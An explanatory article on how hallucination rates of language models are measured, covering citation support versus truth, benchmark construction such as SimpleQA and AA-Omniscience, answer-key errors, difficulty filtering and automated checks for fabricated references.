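# Measuring hallucination in language models with citation and grounding checks, and the limits of fixed question sets

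## What is being measured, and the steps of the measurement

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the reference used to check it. Testers estimate how often a model hallucinates by asking it a fixed list of questions, having it cite sources, and checking its answers against a fixed set of documents called the grounding corpus. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations they find divided by some total.

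A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters) to improve its predictions. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples or graded answers, so that it replies to questions and follows instructions. The facts the model can reproduce are spread across the parameters, not stored as entries that someone could look up, and for a rarely mentioned fact the likeliest-looking continuation may well be wrong. The training text also ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so the parameters hold nothing about later events.

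A model that answers from memory, or "closed-book", has only its parameters and the question. Alternatively, a search engine or database can supply relevant passages as part of the model's input. This usually helps, but the answer can still be wrong because the model can misread a passage or mix it with something wrong from memory.

Asking a model for citations leaves the checker much less to do. Given 200 words about a drug with no sources, a checker has to find evidence, decide which evidence counts, and accept that a document they haven't seen might support the statement. With a citation, the checker can open one document and read it. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, give easy verification as one reason for requiring citations, along with the hope that a model will stick more closely to passages it has to cite. Fan, Delsad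 and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, also require citations so that the checker has a source to work from.

The guideline for dorvanil, a drug invented for this example, contains the sentence "In adults under 50 kg the daily dose should not usually exceed 3 g". A tester asks a model for the highest daily dose for an adult who weighs 45 kg. The model repeats this sentence and cites the guideline.

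### Truth and support

A checker can ask whether that answer is true, or whether the guideline supports it. People often treat these as one question.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a source P as supporting a statement s if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s". The dorvanil answer passes this test because a listener would accept that, according to the guideline, the dose in adults under 50 kg should not usually exceed 3 g. The test does not check whether 3 g is a safe dose. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided absolute judgments about truth, so they take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures.

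All four combinations can occur:

| | The source supports the claim | The source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The model gives the 3 g limit and cites the current guideline. | The model gives the 3 g limit and cites a real dorvanil trial that enrolled nobody under 50 kg. |
| **The claim is false** | The model gives the 3 g limit and cites the guideline, but regulators have since cut the limit to 2 g. | The model gives a limit of 6 g and cites the guideline. |

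Gao and colleagues found many true but unsupported answers with their benchmark, ALCE. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT produced 40.4% of the expected short answers when given five retrieved passages and 38.3% from memory, so the passages made little difference to correctness. Software then attached the best-matching passage to each statement in the answers from memory. The cited passages fully supported 73.6% of statements when the model had read them beforehand and 26.7% when the software had added them afterwards. A tester who checked only whether the answers were correct would miss this difference.

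A citation check cannot catch the opposite case, a claim that is false but supported by the page it cites. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 pairs of claims, each with a correct version and a plausible incorrect one, and gave both versions a matching citation. As incorrect claims replaced more and more of the correct ones, the citation score of an existing benchmark for research agents did not change, while the score from a separate check that searched for outside evidence fell steadily. The citation score was almost certain to stay flat, because it compares each claim only with the page it cites. Still, a reader who took it as a measure of accuracy would have missed every error.

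It is less clear how far truth and support diverge in everyday products. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of the results. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could score (95% interval 45.3 to 68.6). They also graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written, and found no relation between these grades and citation support (the rank correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Overviews without citations did about as well on the physicians' criteria as the rest.

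This is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that support is unrelated to truth. Of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors, and an overview can omit a warning even when its sources support every sentence in it. The automatic checker was also noisy (its labels matched those of human coders on 81% of a 100-statement sample), and such noise tends to push a correlation toward zero.

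For individual claims, truth and citation support seem to go together. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 for factuality when the attached citation supported them, and 2.84 when no page the agent had cited or retrieved supported them. Support is therefore some evidence of truth, but not enough for checking one to replace checking the other.

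Neither check shows whether the model used the source. A model can produce an answer from memory and then attach a document that happens to fit. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, by which they mean genuine reliance on the cited document. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses the same word for whether the citations support the claims. A reader who opens the dorvanil guideline will find the sentence there whether the model used the guideline or answered from memory. If a revision changed the figure, a model answering from memory would still give 3 g.

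### False according to what?

Researchers disagree about what a model's output should be compared with to decide whether it is a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination by what the model had access to. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, such as a document the user pasted in. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it. Inconsistency with real-world facts is a separate problem, which the paper calls factuality.

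Bang and colleagues give examples that show how far their definition of hallucination departs from ordinary usage. Suppose a user supplies a text that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where the Games took place according to the text. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated intrinsically because the answer contradicts the text, even though the Games were in fact in Paris. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, the answer is false because Paris has since held them. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. A model that describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, has hallucinated extrinsically.

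The split is useful because a developer who sees one combined number can't tell which fix to try. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination on this definition but adds no knowledge, while giving it a search tool supplies knowledge it lacked.

Outside testers rarely get to see the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore wrote questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that developers of most advanced models train on Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues accept the definition but object to using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. In a long, open-ended answer, a model may draw on something it learned elsewhere, so an answer that disagrees with a Wikipedia article may still agree with the training data.

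The objection seems right, and one of Bang and colleagues' rules strengthens it. They do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a tester would have to search all of that data to show that nothing supports the statement. The gap is probably small for short questions about well-documented facts, and it mostly disappears for invented bookshops, since the training data should contain nothing about them.

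As a remedy, Fan and colleagues ask the model for verbatim quotations. If the source exists and contains the quoted words, they treat this as evidence that the model is drawing on that document. A correct quotation shows that the source contains the words, but the model may have attached the source afterwards, as Wallat and colleagues found, or read it a moment earlier through web search. An outside tester can establish the narrower point that a claim conflicts with a named reference or has no support in it.

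### Where the method came from

The practice of breaking an answer into small facts and checking each one became widespread after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied it to biographies. They asked three systems about 183 people, and human annotators compared each "atomic fact", a short sentence with one piece of information, with English Wikipedia. For an answer $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is the share of facts that the source supports:

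$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

A model's overall score is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answered, so abstentions are excluded. Min and colleagues wrote "supported by $C$" where others had written "true", because sources conflict and readers differ over which ones they trust. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether $C$ supports a given fact, that all facts matter equally, and that $C$ does not contradict itself. Wikipedia only roughly meets the last condition. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors and traced one to Wikipedia itself, which was inconsistent and wrong.

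ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. PerplexityAI's citations were almost useless for judging which sentences to trust, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones had a citation.

ALCE, also from 2023, scored citations separately from correctness. For two of its three question sets, Gao and colleagues used a Wikipedia snapshot from 20 December 2018 so that later researchers could repeat the test on the same documents.

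For OpenAI's SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used only short questions with a single undisputed answer, which made replies easier to grade. They graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They acknowledged that it was an open question whether accuracy on such questions carries over to long answers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, partly because some of the original answers were wrong.

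### The steps, and what can go wrong at each

Current tests combine these elements, but they follow much the same steps in the same order. Gaps in the documents make a model's hallucination rate look worse than it is, while outdated documents and leaked questions can make it look better. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

1. Fix the corpus. The tester chooses the documents, say every dosing guideline from one national agency, and saves a dated copy, the snapshot. If the dorvanil guideline is missing from the copy, a correct answer looks like an invention. If the agency revises the guideline a month later, the copy will vouch for an answer that has become wrong.

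2. Write the questions and the answer key. The corpus has to settle each answer. "What is the maximum dose of dorvanil?" is a bad question, because the limit depends on body weight. An error in the key costs a correct model a point. Once the questions are public, they may also turn up in the training data of later models.

3. Collect answers with sources. Some replies will be abstentions and others will cite nothing. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. A model with web search may also cite a perfectly good page that lies outside the snapshot.

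4. Split the answers into claims. Whole sentences are too coarse: Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. But each claim also has to make sense alone. Rashkin and colleagues give the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is and when. If the splitter reduces the dorvanil answer to "the daily dose should not exceed 3 g", it has lost both the weight condition and the word "usually", and the checker will be judging a sentence that the model never wrote.

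5. Check each claim. An existence check establishes whether the cited source is real and correctly identified, and a support check compares its content with the claim. Passing one says little about the other. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical questions, nearly all citations from most of the models led to real records, yet of 4,649 real citations only 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them. The checker may also fail to open a page, misjudge it, or miss a claim that differs from its source by one word.

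6. Compute the rate. Suppose a model abstains on 40 of 100 questions and hallucinates on 12 of the other 60. Its hallucination rate is 12% of questions or 20% of attempted answers. Counting claims would give yet another figure. A rate without its total can't be compared with anything.

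## Building the question set and fixing the documents

### Choosing and freezing the documents

Testers usually choose the documents before they write the questions, because a question is only useful if some document settles it. With a narrow corpus, such as one agency's dosing guidelines, testers can judge answers clearly, but only on a small subject. Wikipedia covers far more, but its articles vary in quality and anyone can edit them. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) still required a supporting Wikipedia page for every answer in the closed-book test of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a group of four factuality tests from Google. Like Bang and colleagues, they assumed that developers train on Wikipedia, so a model that fails one of these questions has probably seen the answer and failed to recall it.

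The documents also need a cutoff date, because models' training data ends at different times and a question about last month's events mostly measures how recent that data is. Wei and colleagues required that every SimpleQA question be answerable as of 31 December 2023. For *HALLUHARD*, Fan and colleagues used research papers published up to 2023 and medical guidelines that were public before that year.

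Saving the text itself is safer than saving a link to it. Haas and colleagues found that some of SimpleQA's links were dead and others were irrelevant. For the dorvanil question, a tester would want to store the guideline's full text, its version, the date it was copied and the sentence that gives the 3 g limit. If someone later disputes the answer key, this record shows whether the key was wrong from the start or the guideline changed afterwards.

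Publishers can also influence which questions stay in the set. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because their source websites had used robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, to restrict how AI developers use their pages. Obscure facts often appear on only a few sites, so the removal probably left a larger share of questions about openly available facts.

### Writing questions and confirming the key

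A good question for this kind of test has one short answer that will not change. Wei and colleagues give the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met. "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so the question has to ask which city or which company. Questions about a running television series have to specify the season. Cheng and colleagues also ruled out yes/no questions, since a model can guess those.

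These rules exclude much of what people want to know, such as anything disputed or conditional. Even the dorvanil sentence fits them poorly, because the natural answer key, "3 g", omits the guideline's "usually".

The best check on an answer key is to have a second person answer each question without seeing the first person's answer, as SimpleQA did. Two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Cheng and colleagues had three people check each question in their closed-book test, but showed them a supporting link and a proposed answer that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had found by searching the web. They told the checkers to look beyond the link and reject answers that reliable sources contradicted. I still expect this to catch fewer errors per person than independent answering, because someone who starts from a proposed answer may just look for a page that confirms it.

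Neither method helps when everyone consults the same inaccurate page. Wei and colleagues tried to guard against this by requiring every answer to have sources from two different websites. But Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and other websites often copy from it.

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the test can't show what a model does when there is nothing to find. To test that, a tester has to add questions that the model should decline to answer. Some can ask about things that don't exist, like Bang and colleagues' imaginary bookshop. Others can ask about real things that the documents don't cover, such as the dose of dorvanil for children when the guideline covers only adults. The second kind works only if the tester has told the model to answer from the documents. Otherwise the model may give a correct answer from elsewhere, and the tester has no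 way to check it.

In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues used the same templates to ask about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure paper leaves just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none. If they are right, a test that used only invented names would understate how often models hallucinate.

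Models are also unreliable at abstaining in general. AbstentionBench collects questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing a necessary detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5-thinking, the slower reasoning version of GPT-5, recognised 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, while the earlier o3 model recognised 44%.

### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

AI trainers, people OpenAI employs to write and label examples, wrote the SimpleQA questions. For each question, the trainer also wrote an answer and linked to a page that supported it. The trainer then read four replies to the question from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. For most of the work, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Toward the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one of these versions with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly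 easier questions.

ChatGPT then screened the questions for faults such as missing units, and a second trainer answered each one. Wei and colleagues dropped a question if the two answers differed or if the second trainer thought the answer was disputable or might change.

To estimate how many faults remained, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that the grader had misjudged 15, the trainer had answered 7 incompletely, and the trainer had misread a source in 6. The other 28 came from real faults in the data, so they estimated the error rate at around 3%. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, but Wikipedia and history.com disagree on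 the date.

This audit could only find faults that made the third trainer disagree with the answer key. If all three trainers relied on the same wrong page, the question passed.

Haas and colleagues then cut the set to 1,000 questions. The scores below combine Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the ones it attempted.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
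|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' restrictions | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answered | 1,000 | 55.6 |

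The duplicates could distort comparisons between models. The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, or 2.7% of the total. A model that happened to have learned an accurate list of these dates would have scored almost three points higher than one that hadn't.

The change to numerical answers is more debatable. The original grading instructions required a number to match the key to its last significant figure, so a model that answered 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was wrong because the key was 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. That seems sensible, but another question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and its key now accepts any answer within a range more than 200,000 wide.

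### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used a model to write the 6,000 questions in its benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The company first gathered authoritative sources for each topic, using the most recent version where it could. An automated system built on GPT-5 then wrote, filtered and revised questions based on these sources, and people were involved only in review and validation.

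The revisions dealt with two common faults, ambiguity and dependence on the source text. Many cases could answer "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so the system narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A question about the error "in the example of super.prop" makes sense only to someone looking at that page of documentation, so the system rewrote it to describe the code. It deleted questions that it couldn't repair, including one about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed.

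Jackson and colleagues also estimated a "first answerable date" for each question, the month when the information needed to answer it became public. They favoured recent facts, accepting that this puts models with older training data at a disadvantage. That disadvantage should be small, since fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025.

This method scales much better than SimpleQA's because a tester can add a new topic by supplying new sources, without recruiting people to write hundreds of questions. But a single model wrote, filtered and revised the questions, so its weaknesses could affect every stage. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may also suit models from the GPT-5 family.

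For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated questions that were ambiguous or contained errors, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It also removed the 600 questions it had already published, along with saturated questions, which are now too easy to show differences between models. After it added some new questions, the set had 3,000.

Most models score lower on the new version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes this to the change in questions, not to any decline in the models, so a drop between versions is not evidence that a model has become less truthful. Models have still improved quickly. The best ones answered 39% of the original questions correctly at launch, and Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79% of the harder set.

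### What selecting for difficulty does

Removing easy questions makes sense because a question that every model gets right can't distinguish between them. But the resulting rate describes only the remaining questions, which can be very different from what people ask. Cheng and colleagues began their closed-book test with questions that many users were interested in. They then narrowed these to the least common topics and kept only the questions that five freely downloadable models all got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the final set correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary questions is presumably higher, but the test doesn't measure how much higher.

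Removing even a small share of the questions can change a model's score. In the last step of building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues removed 73 of 1,073 questions, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 2.8 points. They made the test harder deliberately, because correcting the questions had made it easier and they wanted to leave developers room to improve.

Filtering also puts the model used as the filter at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 40 that both get right. If a tester removes every question A answered correctly, 40 remain. A now scores zero and B scores 20 out of 40, although their scores on the full set were equal.

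Real filters are milder than this, and the evidence that they affect scores is suggestive. Haas and colleagues filtered with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, and two later Claude models lost 4.0 and 4.4 points, while GPT-5 and o3 gained slightly. Haas and colleagues also rebalanced the topics, which could explain some of these changes. For their web-search test, Cheng and colleagues removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and that model then had the lowest accuracy of the 15 they tested. It is also one of the smaller models, so it might have done poorly anyway. In their closed-book test, they avoided the problem by filtering with models they did not rank.

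The original SimpleQA results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, even though the trainers had chosen questions that were hard for GPT-4. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude answered 44.5% correctly and GPT-4o 38.0%.

One model can look nearly flawless or very unreliable depending on the question set. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows that GPT-5-thinking, without web access, made errors in 1.1% to 1.4% of its claims on LongFact, a set of prompts asking for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. Fan and colleagues measured an average hallucination rate of 64.8% for the same model on *HALLUHARD*, also without web access.

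The questions can't explain all of that gap, because the checkers differed too. For LongFact, OpenAI had o3 list the claims in an answer and look each one up on the web. Fan and colleagues' checker read the source the model cited, and counted a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support the claim. A true claim with a bad citation would pass the first check but fail the second. Their average also includes coding questions, where one invented function makes the whole reply count as a hallucination.

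Comparisons within each test are cleaner because the checker stays the same, and they show that a change of subject can roughly double or quadruple the error rate. OpenAI's checker found errors in 5.9% of o3's claims on LongFact's concept questions and 24.2% of its claims on requests for biographies. For GPT-5-thinking, the figures were 1.1% and 3.7%. Fan and colleagues' checker found hallucinations in 46.9% of GPT-5-thinking's claims about legal cases and 87.3% of its claims on research questions.

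OpenAI came closer to ordinary use by testing models with web access on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims with errors was 65% smaller for GPT-5-thinking than for o3. This is probably the most relevant comparison for a ChatGPT user, but outsiders can't repeat it without access to similar conversations.

### What wrong keys do to the rate

Let $k$ be the share of wrong keys and $t$ the model's true error rate. If the model never happens to repeat a wrong key's mistake, it loses the point on each of those questions, and its measured error rate is

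$$m = (1-k)\,t + k$$

If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model has a measured error rate of 3%. A model with a true error rate of 2% has a measured rate of 0.97 × 2% + 3%, or about 5%. This matters a great deal for a model that is nearly always right, but hardly at all for one that gets 40% of the questions wrong, as GPT-5-thinking did on SimpleQA without web access.

GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, which Fan and colleagues cite as a sign that the test is almost exhausted. The other 4.9% of questions were not marked correct. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, the formula gives a true error rate of about 2%, so most of the apparent failures would come from errors in the keys.

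This estimate is less certain than it looks. Finding 28 faults in 1,000 questions is consistent with a fault rate of about 2% to 4%, which would put the model's true error rate between roughly 1% and 3%. The assumption that the model never matches a faulty key is also doubtful. Many of SimpleQA's faults are questions with two defensible answers, and a model will sometimes choose the one in the key. If it matched the key on half of the faulty questions, its true error rate would be about 3.5%. At error rates this low, a difference of a point or so between two models is weak evidence of which is more accurate.

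Selecting for difficulty raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because those questions look hard. If 3% of keys are wrong and the filter model correctly answers 40% of the questions with correct keys, keeping only the questions it appears to fail raises the share of wrong keys to about 5%. If the model correctly answers 90% of the questions with correct keys, the share rises to about 24%. Filtering with a better model therefore leaves a larger share of wrong keys, unless someone checks the questions the model appears to fail.

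This may partly explain why Haas and colleagues found so many bad questions. They removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) for ambiguity or conflicting sources, compared with Wei and colleagues' estimate of 3%. They probably applied a stricter standard, but their earlier steps had also favoured questions that all three filter models got wrong.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers to suspect the task or the grader when a model fails every one of many attempts. The advice concerns AI agents but applies equally to a factual question that no model can answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a more thorough approach, in which researchers rechecked every question that at least one model had failed, across fifteen benchmarks. The failures that remain should then be real model errors. The researchers did not recheck questions where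 every model agreed with the answer key, so they would have missed any wrong answer in the key that every model also gave.

When a question set is chosen for difficulty, at least one model fails almost every question, so this approach requires rechecking nearly all of them. Experts have to do the rechecking for specialised subjects like those in AA-Omniscience.

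## Checking that cited sources exist, and what gaps in the index do to the result

An existence check looks for the work a model cites in an index, a searchable list of known publications or laws. This takes far less work than reading the source, and a program can do it for millions of citations. A lookup can fail because the model invented the source, because the index is incomplete, or because the program garbled the citation before searching for it.

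### From a citation to a lookup

Suppose a model cites a trial report called "Dorvanil dosing in adults with low body weight" to support its answer about dorvanil, and gives the authors and year. A typical check of this citation has four steps.

1. Extract the citation. The program finds the reference in the answer and separates the title, authors, year and any identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper.
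2. Normalise it. The program converts the text to lower case and strips out punctuation, so that differences in style don't matter.
3. Look it up. For research papers, the usual indexes are Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and the broader catalogues OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar.
4. Compare the citation with the closest record. An exact match would be too strict, because people and models drop subtitles, misspell names and cite papers under earlier titles.

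Language models did worse than guessing when asked directly whether references were real. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models were right 38% of the time on average.

Mistakes in extracting references can invalidate the results of a citation check. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to a source. A reader's question led to a recheck, and İlter (2026) withdrew the figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. The original program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined DOIs to the text after them, so working DOIs looked invented. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

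For the second audit, İlter took the bibliographies from the papers' source files and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand. This turned up 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged as phantoms was fabricated. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were in papers that the first program had failed to read.

Testers can avoid much of this trouble by asking models for citations in a fixed format, though some models don't comply. Xu and colleagues asked for a fixed format and could not read about 9% of the replies. For one model, they could read less than half. They excluded unreadable replies from the hallucination rate, so that model's rate covers only the minority of replies it formatted properly.

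The comparison step needs a rule for what counts as close enough. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gives each citation a score out of 100:

$$\text{score} = 100\,(0.6\,T + 0.2\,A + 0.2\,Y)$$

Here $A$ and $Y$ measure how well the cited authors and year match the record. $T$ is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two titles. Naser treats a score of 80 or more as confirmation that the work exists.

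Suppose the trial's full title is "Dorvanil dosing in adults with low body weight: results of a randomised trial". If a model omits the subtitle but gets everything else right, it matches 8 of the title's 13 words, and the citation scores 77 and counts as a hallucination. A citation with the full title and the right year but entirely invented authors scores 80 and counts as real.

The second kind of error is common among fabricated references. Nine of İlter's 13 were what İlter calls chimeric: they combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of them carried the correct identifier for the work they distorted. One of these cited the paper that introduced the Self-Refine method, with an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only checked whether the identifier worked would have passed it.

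İlter's own automated pass marked only five of the 13 fabrications as likely fakes. It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Most of the 49 references it marked as likely fakes were real.

### How the cut-off changes the rate

Naser asked ten models for references on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. The models had no search tool. Naser's program looked up 69,557 references in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. At the cut-off of 80, the share of references it could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

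Naser also calculated the rates with a cut-off of 65. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Unconfirmed at 80 | Unconfirmed at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Changing the cut-off from 80 to 65 more than halves some rates and barely changes others. It also changes how the ten models rank. GPT-5-nano drops from second-best to fifth, while Llama 4 Maverick rises from fourth to second.

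The lower cut-off of 65 seems more accurate. Naser drew 75 references from each of three score bands and had another model search the web for them. It found all 75 that scored 80 or more, 71 that scored 65 to 79, and 8 that scored below 65. So nearly all the references in the middle band were real, yet the main results count them as hallucinations.

These samples allow a rough correction. Across all ten models, 42% of references scored below 80, with about 24% in the middle band and 17% below it. If the samples are typical, only about 17% of all the references were invented. Naser describes the published rates as upper bounds, but a bound more than twice the likely figure is not much use as an estimate. The correction is uncertain because the samples were small and a language model did the checking. It also can't correct the rates for individual models, whose errors may differ.

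There is still a case for the higher cut-off. A reference in the middle band may have the wrong year or a mangled title, which can make the paper hard to find. A tester measuring citation accuracy could reasonably count that as an error. But the source isn't invented, and a single rate that combines inaccurate and invented references will mostly reflect the milder problem of inaccuracy.

Gaps in the indexes may affect Naser's comparison between fields. The share of citations that couldn't be confirmed was 50.1% in structural engineering and 26.6% in language technology. Naser suggests that models have seen less of the engineering literature, much of which is behind paywalls. That is plausible, but the three indexes could also hold less of it, and the rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

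### Why most flags can be wrong

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 40 fields of computer science. They asked each model for batches of 10, 20 or 30 references and extracted 331,809 in total. Their program searched DBLP (a computer science catalogue) and Google Scholar, then the wider web. If it found nothing, a language model extracted the reference again in case the first extraction was wrong. The program compared only titles and required a similarity above 0.9, which allows about one or two different words in a long title.

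The share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 50.92%. Gaps in the indexes contribute very little to these rates. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the flagged references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid. Only three of the other eight were works that the indexes covered poorly.

The rule probably also lets some fabrications through, because it ignores authors and so passes a real title with invented authors. Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that had passed and found none that cited a nonexistent work, but they weren't checking for false descriptions of real works.

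Two models appear in both audits, and each model's results differ a lot between them. DeepSeek V3.1 had 28.9% unconfirmed references in Naser's audit at the cut-off of 80, and 14.23% in Xu and colleagues'. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 33.5% and 45.84%. The audits used different fields, prompts and match rules, so there is no reason to expect agreement, and a citation hallucination rate for Llama 4 Maverick is not meaningful without the details of the test.

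Neither audit provides much evidence about the best current models. Naser left out the largest systems, and the newest model Xu and colleagues tested dates from September 2025. Xu and colleagues turned on web search in some runs and saw no consistent effect, but they used a third-party service whose search setting may not have activated the model developers' own search tools.

The same program performed very differently on published papers. Xu and colleagues ran it on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at leading conferences on AI and computer security, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these and found that only 739 were invalid. Of the rest, 1,301 were real papers and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

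The program wrongly flagged roughly 2% of the real references in the test of models, but only about 0.08% of those in the published papers. Real references outnumbered invalid ones in the papers by about 3,000 to 1, however, so even this small error rate produced more false alarms than true ones.

As a model improves and invents fewer references, real references flagged by mistake make up a larger share of all flags. These false flags inflate a low hallucination rate much as wrong answer keys do. If a model invents 1% of its references, and a program catches all of them but also flags 2% of the real ones, the measured rate is about 3% and two thirds of the flags are wrong.

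Ready-made citation checkers can be quite inaccurate. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. Each checker wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged the fewest, 20, but missed 15 faulty references. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but they are enough to show that a flag alone doesn't establish that a reference is faulty.

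The usual remedy for gaps in an index is to search a second source. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a program first searched OpenAlex, then passed every missing or partly matching reference to a model with web search. This helps with papers that OpenAlex has not yet added and preprints that it lists only in their published form. Reviewers agreed with the final verdicts in 93% of cases. That is accurate enough for a model that invents a third of its references, but the remaining error is too large to measure a fabrication rate of 1%.

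### Estimating a total without judging each reference

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of invented references without identifying individual ones. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles, and tracked how the share of references without a match changed over time.

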